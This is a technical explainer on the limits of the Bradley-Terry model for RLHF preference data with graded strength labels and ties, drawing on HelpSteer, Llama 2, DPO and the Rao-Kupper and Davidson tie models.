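# The Bradley-Terry model and preference data with ties or degrees of strength: its limits and the ordinal alternatives

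## Graded comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, is a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each item has a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that one item beats the other. The model is now central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for making language models more helpful. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to give chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

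The Bradley-Terry model allows only two outcomes, A wins or B wins, but annotation forms often offer more options, such as "slightly better", "much better" or "about the same". Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, that almost everyone still reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Whether this does any harm depends on what information the extra options carry and how the model uses the answers that remain.

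### What annotators record

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe a preference dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA and print part of the instructions that its annotators worked from. One example prompt wants a list of four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, with lower-case letters starting from D as item markers. Response 1 offers planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, marked d to g. Response 2 offers photosynthesis, respiration, exercise and planting more trees, marked with capitals, and gets the facts about respiration wrong. An annotator may answer:

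- −3: Response 1 is much better
- −2: Response 1 is better
- −1: Response 1 is slightly better
- +1: Response 2 is slightly better
- +2: Response 2 is better
- +3: Response 2 is much better
- neither response is valid

The instructions give −3 as the right answer here. Negative numbers favour the first response, which is easy to get backwards. The last option is for pairs where both responses fail badly, such as two different wrong answers to a question about the time in Singapore.

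The grade "slightly better" is for two responses that are equally correct and follow the prompt equally well, and differ only in small matters of clarity, formatting or taste. "Better" covers, among other cases, pairs in which one response is clearly better but the other is still acceptable. "Much better" applies when only one response is correct or only one follows the instructions.

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, and told them to prefer the shorter answer when two responses were otherwise equal. Some annotators still wrote in their justifications that the two responses were equal.

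Annotators could not report a tie, but the published dataset still contains 0s because its labels are averages. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgments closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and rounded the mean to a whole number. Under these rules, three judgments produce a 0 only when two people choose "slightly better" for one response and the third chooses "slightly better" for the other, so a 0 means a split vote on a close pair.

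The labels in HelpSteer2-Preference are distributed as follows. The outer rows are calculated by subtraction from each side's total, which is 36.5% for Response 1 and 41.6% for Response 2.

| Overall label | Meaning | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| −3 or −2 | Response 1 much better, or better | 21.7% |
| −1 | Response 1 slightly better | 14.8% |
| 0 | Split vote | 22% |
| +1 | Response 2 slightly better | 18.5% |
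| +2 or +3 | Response 2 better, or much better | 23.1% |

More than half of the pairs therefore have a label of −1, 0 or +1. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), uses the same scale on 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many. In its general, science and coding subsets, the labels cluster near −2 and +2, with fewer in between. In the multilingual subset they peak near 0, as in the older dataset.

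Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A different vendor supplied the multilingual annotators and may have trained them to hedge more, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. Neither reason fits all the data. Scale AI, the vendor behind the two-peaked subsets, also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labels peak at 0. The coding and multilingual prompts both came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. Annotators seem to choose "better" more often in some projects than in others, and a method that relies on fixed meanings for the grades must account for this difference.

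Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta collected for its Llama 2 chat models in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two different variants of the model, and had to choose one. They then graded their choice on a four-point scale as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest grade covers both a tiny preference and uncertainty, but annotators who used it still had to choose one response over the other.

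Its share grew sharply over the batches, while the share of "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute the shift to newer models writing the responses, since two good answers are hard to tell apart. If they are right, handling weak labels becomes a bigger problem as models improve.

Rating scales differ between projects. Lambert shows an eight-point scale without a tie from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, and a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, like the one used by the public leaderboard LMArena. He notes that the number of points and the presence of a tie both affect the data collected.

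### From rewards to probabilities

Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model makes each response's chance of winning proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(A preferred) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves an expression in the reward gap alone, d = r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = σ(d)

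Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at d = 0. The probability that B wins is 1 − σ(d), so the probabilities of the two outcomes sum to 1 and a third answer has probability zero.

Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probability, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the reward of another response to the same prompt. The best reward model in Wang and colleagues' work on HelpSteer2-Preference gave responses in RewardBench, a standard test set, scores between −33.5 and 2.65. A response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the chosen response as the rejected one.

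The training loss follows from the probability. Suppose that a dataset holds n pairs, and let d now stand for the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. If the judgments are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product σ(d₁) × σ(d₂) × … × σ(dₙ). Maximum likelihood means finding the network weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a maximum into a minimum. Each pair then contributes

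loss = −log σ(d)

When the gap d is 0, the loss is log 2, about 0.69, and it falls towards zero as d grows. Its slope is −(1 − σ(d)), so pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide gap have little further effect on the weights, while pairs it ranks the wrong way round have a large effect.

### The gap as log-odds

Imagine that many annotators judge the same pair and a share p of them choose A. With d again meaning A's reward minus B's, the average loss is

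−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The derivative of this expression with respect to d is σ(d) − p, which is zero when σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives

d = log(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of A being chosen. The fitted gap is 0 when annotators split evenly, 0.41 when 60% choose A (odds of 3 to 2), 1.10 at 75%, and 2.94 at 95% (odds of 19 to 1). If annotators are unanimous, there is no finite fitted gap, because a larger gap always lowers the loss.

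Preference datasets usually record only one direction per pair, so each pair looks unanimous on its own. In practice, two things limit the gaps between scores. First, the network has to score similar responses similarly, and annotators disagree across similar pairs, so their disagreement has an effect something like that of the share p. Second, developers stop training early. Wang and colleagues and Touvron and colleagues both trained their reward models for a single pass over the data because longer training led to overfitting.

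Because the score gap is a log-odds, a large gap means that people reliably choose A, which can happen even when A is only slightly better. If two answers are equally good but differ in length, annotators who follow the NVIDIA instruction to prefer the shorter one will all mark it "slightly better". Since they all agree on the direction, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even though every annotator called the pair close.

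### The same model inside DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the Bradley-Terry model but drops the separate reward model. RLHF normally trains the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty of strength β that keeps it close to the reference, a frozen copy of the starting model. The best policy for that goal gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities of the response under the policy and the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, which leaves d = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)). DPO adjusts the policy's weights to lower −log σ(d). As Wang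 and colleagues note, ordinary DPO corresponds to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and neither uses a strength label.

### Binary, ordinal and cardinal information

A binary label records which response is better. An ordinal label also grades the difference, for example as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". These grades are ordered, but the distances between them have no defined size. On a cardinal scale, distances are measured in a unit. The reward gap is cardinal because increasing it from 1 to 2 changes the log-odds by as much as increasing it from 2 to 3.

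The labels from −3 to +3 are names for ordered grades, although writing them as integers makes them look cardinal. The annotators' instructions don't make the step from "slightly better" to "better" equal to the step from "better" to "much better". The labels −1 and +1 are two points apart, yet the form has no answer between them. Both HelpSteer datasets average three such labels, which treats them as measurements. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ordinal case from ordinary classification, in which the categories have no order, and from regression, in which the target is a continuous number.

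Before comparing two responses, the annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference rated each one separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. "Slightly better" most often (58.0%) went with a difference of one point between the ratings, and strong preferences nearly always (93.4%) went with a difference of three or four. This supports the order of the grades, but the ratings cannot show how far apart the grades are, because the ratings are ordinal too. They also miss some preferences, since annotators still showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

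Binarising a seven-level label keeps only its sign. The labels −3, −2 and −1 become "Response 1 chosen", the three positive labels become "Response 2 chosen", and 0 yields no preference. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* binarises the newer dataset this way for DPO. For a 0, the code enters Response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected response and logs a warning. The gap is then zero for any weights, so the loss stays at log 2 and the pair has no influence on training. For reward models, Wang and colleagues leave the zeros out of both datasets, which has the same effect.

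Binarising removes the difference between strong and weak preferences. Suppose the network scores the preferred response 0.41 higher in two pairs, one labelled "much better" and the other "slightly better". Both pairs have a loss of 0.51, and training pushes both gaps upwards equally strongly. Weak preferences are common in HelpSteer2-Preference, where about 43% of the pairs left after removing those labelled zero are labelled only "slightly better".

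Results from Llama 2 suggest that the difference between grades is real. Touvron and colleagues trained one helpfulness reward model on direction alone and tested it on held-out pairs of each grade. It picked the annotator's choice in 79.1% of the "significantly better" pairs, 66.9% of the "better" pairs, 59.8% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.5% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, where chance would give 50%. The grade therefore carries information about how reliable the direction is, which a binary loss does not use. However, annotators agree only moderately on the raw labels, so binarising them also removes some noise.

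Researchers use the grades in two ways. Some keep the Bradley-Terry model and adjust its loss so that a pair's contribution depends on the strength of its label. Others replace the model with one that has a probability for every grade, including ties. Afsharrad and colleagues argue for replacement because, in their view, the adjustments don't explain how a person arrives at "slightly better" rather than "better", and they need numbers that someone has to pick by hand each time the scale changes. Adjustments are easier to adopt, since they need only a small change to existing training code. A developer who doubts that the grades mean much can still binarise them and lose little.

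## Where strength labels break the model's assumptions

Two invented pairs of responses illustrate the problem. In the consensus pair, both responses are correct but A is a little tidier, so every annotator calls A slightly better. In the polarised pair, A is long and thorough while B is short and direct. Annotators care a lot about this difference but disagree about which they prefer, so 60% call A significantly better and 40% call B significantly better.

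| | Consensus pair | Polarised pair |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 100% "A slightly better" | 60% "A significantly better", 40% "B significantly better" |
| Share choosing A | 100% | 60% |
| Bradley-Terry gap | no finite value | 0.41 |

Minimising the loss keeps pushing the consensus pair's gap towards infinity even though nobody saw a big difference in that pair, while the gap for the polarised pair, in which everybody saw a big difference, settles at 0.41.

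Real pairs often divide annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines HelpSteer2, the collection of individual ratings behind HelpSteer2-Preference, and measures each annotator's preference by the difference between their overall scores for the two responses. A difference of one point counts as a slight preference, and two or more as a significant one. In 24% of the pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. Pairs as polarised as the invented example, in which every annotator feels strongly, must be rarer than that.

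### Only two outcomes

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "about the same" or "neither response is valid". It also gives no way to calculate how likely "slightly better" is compared with "significantly better".

*Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem on a platform where volunteers compare videos. A volunteer moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show which video deserves wider recommendation and by how much, and the platform rescales this to a number r between −1 and 1. It then uses r in a Bradley-Terry loss, log(1 + exp(−rt)), where t is the score of the video that a positive r favours minus the score of the other. At r = 0 the loss is log 2 whatever the value of t, so leaving the slider in the middle has the same effect as not answering. Hoang and colleagues point out that a middle rating more plausibly means that the two videos should have similar scores.

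Ratings just off centre have a related problem. At r = 0.1 the loss still falls as long as t grows, though its initial slope is only a tenth of that at r = 1, so even a volunteer's tiny preference pushes the fitted gap toward infinity. Dropping ties or counting them as half wins fixes the problem for ratings at the centre but not for these weak preferences.

### Size inferred from frequency

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one way annotators could behave that would make the Bradley-Terry formula hold. Every response has a fixed true reward. Each annotator perceives that reward plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the higher perceived value. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, independently for each comparison, then the share of annotators who choose A is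 exactly σ(d). Other assumptions lead to the same formula, but these make it easy to see where strength labels cause problems.

Suppose the biases have a spread b, and write μ for a true reward. The probability becomes

P(A preferred) = σ((μ_A − μ_B) / b)

Choices determine only the ratio of the true difference in reward to the spread of the noise, b. The Bradley-Terry model fixes b at 1 for every pair, so any variation in b between pairs appears as variation in the estimated reward.

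In the consensus pair, the true difference is small, but annotators hardly vary. A difference of 0.3 with a spread (b) of 0.05 gives a gap of 6, so A wins 99.8% of the time. In the polarised pair, the spread is wide. If b is 1 and the gap is 0.41, about 45% of annotators would perceive a difference smaller than 1 in either direction, and many of them would presumably answer "slightly better". If b is 5 and the true difference is 2, the gap is almost the same (0.40), but only about 10% would perceive a difference that small. Strength labels therefore carry information about b, but the binary model has no separate parameter for it.

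Some decision analysts read a difference in value as a strength of preference. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn a decision maker's priorities from pairwise choices. It justifies this by arguing that differences on its value scale measure intensity of preference, and that a larger difference should make the higher-valued option more likely to be chosen. This seems reasonable for one person. Training a reward model requires the opposite inference, from how often a response is preferred to the size of the difference in value, and usually draws on the choices of many people.

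*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a counterexample to inferring strength of preference from choice rates. In one pair, the responses differ only in that one has an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry score gaps would be about equally large, although the spelling error is trivial and the dangerous advice could injure someone. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Lambert cites him among the critics of treating them as the same.

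Whitfill and Slocum also had five annotators state how much they would pay to swap one response for the other in each of more than 25,000 pairs. In a pair with a payment label of 6.34, the preferred response explains common data structures and the other is a spreadsheet error message. In a pair labelled 0.13, both responses correctly explain "nuclear family" and the preferred one is more formal.

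The pooled payments have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This evidence is weak, because the model requires logistic noise around each pair's own reward gap but doesn't restrict the distribution of payments pooled across pairs. They also trained one model on payments and another on binary choices, then compared the implied reward gaps with held-out payments. The payment model's squared error was 56% smaller, but some of that advantage arises because only that model was trained on payments, the quantity used for scoring. The spelling example is a stronger argument against Bradley-Terry than either of these results.

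### Why one label per pair hides the contradiction

A leaderboard can measure choice frequencies directly. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 comparisons per model on average. By contrast, each response in a typical reward-model dataset appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels. Estimating a separate score for every response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

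A neural reward model avoids this by scoring features of the text. Suppose the training set contains the consensus pair and the polarised pair, with one label each. The consensus pair is labelled "A chosen", and the polarised pair has a 60% chance of getting the same label. If it does, the loss treats the two labels identically.

The network can distinguish the pairs only by how similar pairs elsewhere in the data were labelled. When one response is merely tidier, nearly every label favours it, so the network learns a large gap for tidiness. Labels for pairs with one long and one short answer split 60 to 40, so the network learns a gap near 0.41.

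Whitfill and Slocum object that nobody can recover a choice frequency from a single comparison, which is true for a pair in isolation. But for a pair with many neighbours, Sun and colleagues prove that the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate, provided that preferences vary smoothly with the numerical features of the text and training gets close enough to the lowest loss. The network still recovers only a frequency, so the contradiction with the strength labels remains. A developer is unlikely to notice it, because no single row of the dataset has strong labels on both sides and every fitted gap is finite.

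Disagreement can be missing from the published dataset even when several annotators label each pair. Suppose five annotators judge the polarised pair under NVIDIA's filtering rules, and three answer −3 and two answer +3. The three closest labels are all −3, so the published label is −3 and the two +3 answers are discarded. If only three people judge the pair and they split two to one, their labels span six points, so the pair is excluded.

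### One scale for everyone

Two annotators can agree on which option is better even if one calls every difference significant and the other never does, so binary labels don't require a shared scale of strength. The annotators' different uses of the scale become a problem when a dataset averages their grades or a loss function treats the grades as numbers.

Hoang and colleagues show two Tournesol contributors who compared similar videos. One kept the slider near the middle, while the other moved it much further towards the ends. The platform's model assumes both use the slider the same way, so differences between their scores will reflect their habits more than their opinions. Hoang and colleagues want to learn a separate correction for each contributor. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, which is simpler but works only if everyone has seen a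 similar mix of pairs.

More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part in HelpSteer3-Preference. Their labels have a standard deviation of 2.04 points in the general subset and 1.70 in the multilingual subset, which a different vendor annotated. The instructions allow for such differences because the grades overlap. Wang and colleagues told annotators to use "slightly better" when the helpfulness ratings differ by at most one point, "better" for one or two points, and "much better" for two or more. Annotators can therefore choose between two grades when the ratings differ by one point or by two.

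The wording of the instructions also changed between the datasets. The older instructions call the clearer of two correct answers "better", while the newer ones use that label only if the answer is significantly clearer.

Differences in scale use can even look like polarisation. If people with mild but opposite tastes all used the strongest grade freely, their labels would match those of the polarised pair.

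### How far annotators agree

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The raw labels scored 0.489, which they call moderate. Filtering to the three closest of five labels raised kappa to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. This filter would raise agreement even among people who guess, so the later figures reflect the filter more than the annotators. The subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference score between 0.857 and 0.897, also after filtering.

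Kappa also mixes direction with strength. It weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two labels, so −1 against +1 counts as the same amount of disagreement as +1 against +3, even though the annotators in the second case agree on which response is better and differ only on how much better it is.

The filtering rules allow a rough estimate of how often annotators disagreed about direction, regardless of strength. Labels on the same side of the scale differ by at most two points, so a task can exceed the two-point limit only if the three annotators with the closest labels disagree about direction. The researchers dropped 10% of tasks for exceeding the limit. These tasks and the split votes labelled 0 make up about 30% of the total. The full panels, including the outliers, must have split at least as often.

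Agreement on the exact grade cannot be higher than agreement on direction, since two people who choose the same grade have also chosen the same response. This is a good reason to be careful with methods that rely heavily on a single annotator's grade.

### Independent labels

Maximum likelihood estimation can multiply the probabilities of the labels only if the labels are independent given the score gaps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this independence among the Bradley-Terry assumptions and explains it as "no annotator effects".

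The polarised pair causes trouble here because, in practice, one person labels many pairs. If a new, randomly chosen annotator labelled every pair, each label on the polarised pair would be an independent draw with a 60% chance of favouring A. But someone who wants short answers chooses B in that pair, then the short response in the next pair and the one after that. The loss counts these labels as separate evidence for brevity, although they all come from one person's taste. The problem grows when a few people supply most of the labels, as on Tournesol. Strength labels add another dependence, because an annotator who likes extreme grades will use them on pair after pair.

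Sorting annotators into camps would help, but binary labels may not allow it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that, when annotators are of different types, identifying the underlying distribution of preferences takes rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. Strength labels offer a partial clue because they can differ when the binary data are identical. A 60/40 split with "significantly better" on both sides suggests two camps, while the same split with "slightly better" on both sides suggests that few annotators care.

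### Swapped responses

Swapping A and B changes the sign of the gap d, and σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). For graded labels, the same symmetry requires a +2 before the swap to be as likely as a −2 after it. Annotators who tend to favour whichever response they read second break this symmetry.

Annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference preferred Response 2 more often than Response 1, by about five percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger language models may have written Response 2 more often, or that the response annotators read last may have made a stronger impression. In the separate helpfulness ratings, Response 2 also scored higher more often (39.3% to 33.9%), which fits the first explanation, though reading order could have affected those ratings too.

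The distribution of grades suggests that reading order is a more likely explanation than better writing. Response 2 gets "slightly better" about 25% more often than Response 1, but gets the two stronger grades combined only about 6% more often. A small bias from reading order would change close calls but not clear ones, whereas better writing should also show up in the strong grades.

Even if reading order caused the whole lean, its effect would be only about 0.13 in log-odds, a third of the polarised pair's gap. Wang and colleagues call it small next to the position bias of language models used as judges, for which they cite figures between 25% and 75%. The lean also varies between subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference. The average label is +0.03 in the general subset and −0.13 in the coding subset, where the first response did slightly better. Randomising the order stops the bias from systematically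 favouring A or B, but some noise remains in the close pairs.

### Three readings of "significantly better"

How a reward model should use a strength label depends on what the annotator meant by it. "Significantly better" could describe the intensity of the preference, the annotator's confidence, or a guess at how many other people would agree.

Afsharrad and colleagues assume that strength labels measure intensity, since they want the reward gap to match the label in size as well as direction. The reward then works like a utility, so it makes sense to average it over people. Let a slight preference have size s and a significant one size S. The consensus pair averages s, and the polarised pair averages 0.6S − 0.4S = 0.2S. The polarised pair should therefore have the larger gap only if S is more than five times s. If s is 1 and S is 3, the consensus pair has the larger average, 1 against 0.6.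 Bradley-Terry then puts the two pairs in the right order but makes their gaps far too different. Ordered grades alone can't determine how large S is relative to s, which is why Whitfill and Slocum ask for amounts of money.

The sizes of reward differences matter when training has to trade one prompt against another. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a medical error worth 100 units and a second makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but the first is far more useful. They prove that no algorithm that uses only binary choices can always find the most preferred model. Such trade-offs occur in practice. In a DPO run that they tracked on 100 validation examples, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. Sun and colleagues stress a different use, in which a reward model only has to pick out the best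 response, so only the order of the rewards matters.

If annotators are reporting confidence, the label measures how likely their choice is to be right. Suppose five unsure annotators judge the consensus pair, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all five choose A, the odds that A is better are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so a large score gap is reasonable even though every label is weak. The polarised pair is harder to explain, because confident annotators should rarely disagree unless the question has no single right answer.

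Annotators may also be predicting other people's choices, marking "slightly better" when the choice is a matter of taste and "significantly better" when almost anyone would make the same choice. The reward gap should then be the log-odds of the true share of people who prefer one response to the other, exactly as in Bradley-Terry. The error is in the annotators' predictions, since they expected a divided vote on the consensus pair and a nearly unanimous one on the polarised pair.

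NVIDIA's instructions mix these readings. They describe "slightly better" as "minor or a matter of personal preference", which covers both low intensity and expected disagreement. They describe the next grade as "clearly better", which sounds more like confidence. Llama 2's lowest grade is just as mixed, and so is the zero level in Afsharrad and colleagues' framework, which stands for either rough equality or uncertainty.

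The available data don't show which of the three readings is correct. Llama 2's reward model predicted strong labels more accurately than weak ones, but we would expect that under all three. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the labels correlate at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This is some evidence for the intensity reading, although a confident annotator might also rate the two responses further apart.

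Asking about strength and confidence separately would help. Tournesol, for example, has a slider for strength and an optional confidence rating from 0 to 3. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators reported that stating a payment took roughly 6–10% longer than making a plain choice.

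## Ties: discarding them, counting half wins, and giving them a probability

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to a tie, so a developer whose annotators can answer "about the same" must decide how to handle those answers before training. To keep the binary model, the developer can drop the tied pairs, pick a winner anyway, or apply the half-win rule, which counts a tie as half a win for each side. Otherwise, the developer can use a model that gives ties their own probability.

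This choice affects a lot of data. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a paper named after its training method, counts ties in common preference datasets. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses, 17.0% of 383,000 pairs have equal scores. In a public collection of conversations from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, 29.4% of comparisons are ties.

### Keeping the binary loss

Developers commonly drop ties, and often weak preferences too. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Meta's Llama 3 team trained with DPO only on pairs whose chosen response was labeled "better" or "significantly better". The Qwen2 team generated several responses to each prompt and paired the ones their reward model scored highest and lowest. Both methods give clean training pairs, but they waste labels, and training never includes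 pairs whose reward gap should be small.

An annotation form can force a choice of winner, as with Llama 2's "negligibly better / unsure" option, and so can a file format that requires one chosen and one rejected response. In a popular binarised version of UltraFeedback, 12.1% of the pairs have equal scores, yet each has a "chosen" response. Guo and colleagues print one such pair, in which both answers score 8.5 and describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, in a different order.

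The half-win rule keeps the tied pair and splits the loss between the two directions:

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

When a tie counts as half a win for each of A and B, the slope of the loss is σ(d) − ½, where d is A's reward minus B's. The slope has the same sign as d, so training on a tie moves the gap towards zero. For an outright win for A, the slope is σ(d) − 1, which is always negative, so training increases d at every gap. At d = 2, the slopes are 0.38 for a tie and −0.12 for a win, so a single tie outweighs three wins for A.

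Choosing the winner of a tie by coin flip gives the same slope on average as counting the tie as half a win for each side, because σ(d) − 1 and σ(d) average to σ(d) − ½. In practice the coin flip is worse, because most pairs have only one label and a large network can memorise the outcome of the flip.

Chess has long scored a draw as half a win, and early RLHF papers treated ties the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained reward models on people's choices between short video clips. It set the target to one half when someone judged two clips equally good, and left the pair out when someone judged them incomparable. *WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021), which trained a language model to answer questions with a web browser, also used one half as the target for ties.

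### Rao-Kupper: a threshold of perception

In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper derived a model of ties from the idea that some judges cannot detect small differences, and so should declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is too small.

Suppose again that an annotator perceives the reward gap d plus standard logistic noise. Under Bradley-Terry, A wins whenever this perceived difference is above zero. Rao and Kupper require it to pass a threshold α in either direction:

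- above α, A wins, with probability σ(d − α)
- below −α, B wins, with probability σ(−d − α)
- in between, the annotator declares a tie, with the remaining probability

The remaining probability simplifies to (e^(2α) − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α). When α = 0, ties have probability zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equally good responses tie with probability (e^α − 1)/(e^α + 1), which is one half when α = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Many papers use e^α as the parameter, written θ, φ or ν.

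A tie affects training much as it does under the half-win rule, but more strongly. At d = 3 with α = ln 3, the slope of the tie loss is 0.85, compared with 0.45 under the half-win rule.

### Davidson: odds that ties leave alone

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from Luce's choice axiom, a principle in the theory of choice. Applied to a pair, it requires the odds of A winning against B winning to depend only on the strengths of A and B, whatever other answers are available. In terms of rewards:

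P(A wins) / P(B wins) = e^d

The Rao-Kupper model does not follow this rule. At d = 1 and α = ln 3, its odds of a win to a loss are 4.35 to 1, while the rule gives e¹, or 2.72 to 1.

Davidson added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(tie) = ν √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

By the choice axiom P(B wins) is P(A wins) × e^(−d), so P(tie) is ν e^(−d/2) × P(A wins). The three probabilities must sum to 1, which leaves win, tie and loss with the odds

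e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2)

Two equally good responses tie with probability ν/(ν + 2), so they tie half the time when ν = 2. Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this formula has ν, so their setting of ν = 1 corresponds to ν = 2 here.

| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper with α = ln 3 (win / tie / loss) | Davidson with ν = 2 (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% / 50.0% / 25.0% | 25.0% / 50.0% / 25.0% |
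| 1 | 47.5% / 41.5% / 10.9% | 38.7% / 47.0% / 14.3% |
| 3 | 87.0% / 11.4% / 1.6% | 66.8% / 29.8% / 3.3% |

If the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models give evenly matched responses the same probability of a tie, that probability falls more slowly in Davidson's model as the gap in strength widens. Rao-Kupper is the three-grade case of the ordered-threshold model, and Davidson is the three-grade case of the adjacent-category model.

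### What the shortcuts do to the gap

We can use these two models to calculate the reward gap that a binary loss would recover from unlimited data if annotators behaved as one of the models describes.

| How annotators behave | True gap | Fitted gap, ties dropped | Fitted gap, half-win rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, α = ln 3 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Rao-Kupper, α = ln 3 | 3 | 3.98 | 2.54 |
| Davidson, ν = 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
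| Davidson, ν = 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

Dropping ties is harmless under Davidson's model because the choice axiom fixes the odds of a win against a loss at e^d, and removing ties doesn't change those odds.

Under Rao-Kupper, dropping ties inflates the gap, because the threshold turns a larger share of the weaker response's wins into ties. At a true gap of 1, Bradley-Terry annotators would choose A 73.1% of the time and B 26.9%. With α = ln 3, the threshold turns about a third of A's wins into ties and nearly three fifths of B's. At this threshold, small gaps grow by half, while large ones grow by at most ln 3. The inflated gaps also no longer add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, the fitted gaps sum to 2.94, but a direct comparison of A with C would give 2.80, so a single fit to all three pairs has to compromise between the two values.

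The half-win rule errs in the other direction. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove a formula for annotators who follow Rao-Kupper but have to choose a winner, and who choose at random when they see a tie. Random choices have the same average effect as half wins, so the formula covers both. With θ = e^α, it is

fitted gap = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

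The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the gap. Its size never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 at θ = 3. Liu and colleagues argue that this is large compared with the gaps in real data. In an earlier study they cite, ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, gave 83.6% of the pairs an average gap between −0.6 and 2.94.

Neither shortcut reverses the order of two responses in these calculations, but they distort the size of the gap between them. That matters mainly when training trades off one prompt against another.

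### Half wins as two judges

In the table, the half-win rule gives exactly half the true gap under Davidson's model with ν = 2. This holds at every gap. The three odds sum to e^(d/2) + 2 + e^(−d/2), which is the square of e^(d/4) + e^(−d/4). Dividing each by this sum gives

- win: σ(d/2)²
- tie: 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2)
- loss: σ(−d/2)²

These are the probabilities for two independent judges who each follow the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of d/2. A wins if both choose A, B wins if both choose B, and the pair ties if they disagree.

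The losses match too. Under Davidson's model with ν = 2, a win for A has a loss of −2 log σ(d/2), which is twice the Bradley-Terry loss at half the gap. A tie has a loss of −log σ(d/2) − log σ(−d/2) − log 2, which is twice the half-win loss at half the gap, minus a constant that doesn't affect training. So a developer who uses the half-win rule is already fitting this model, except that every fitted gap is half as large.

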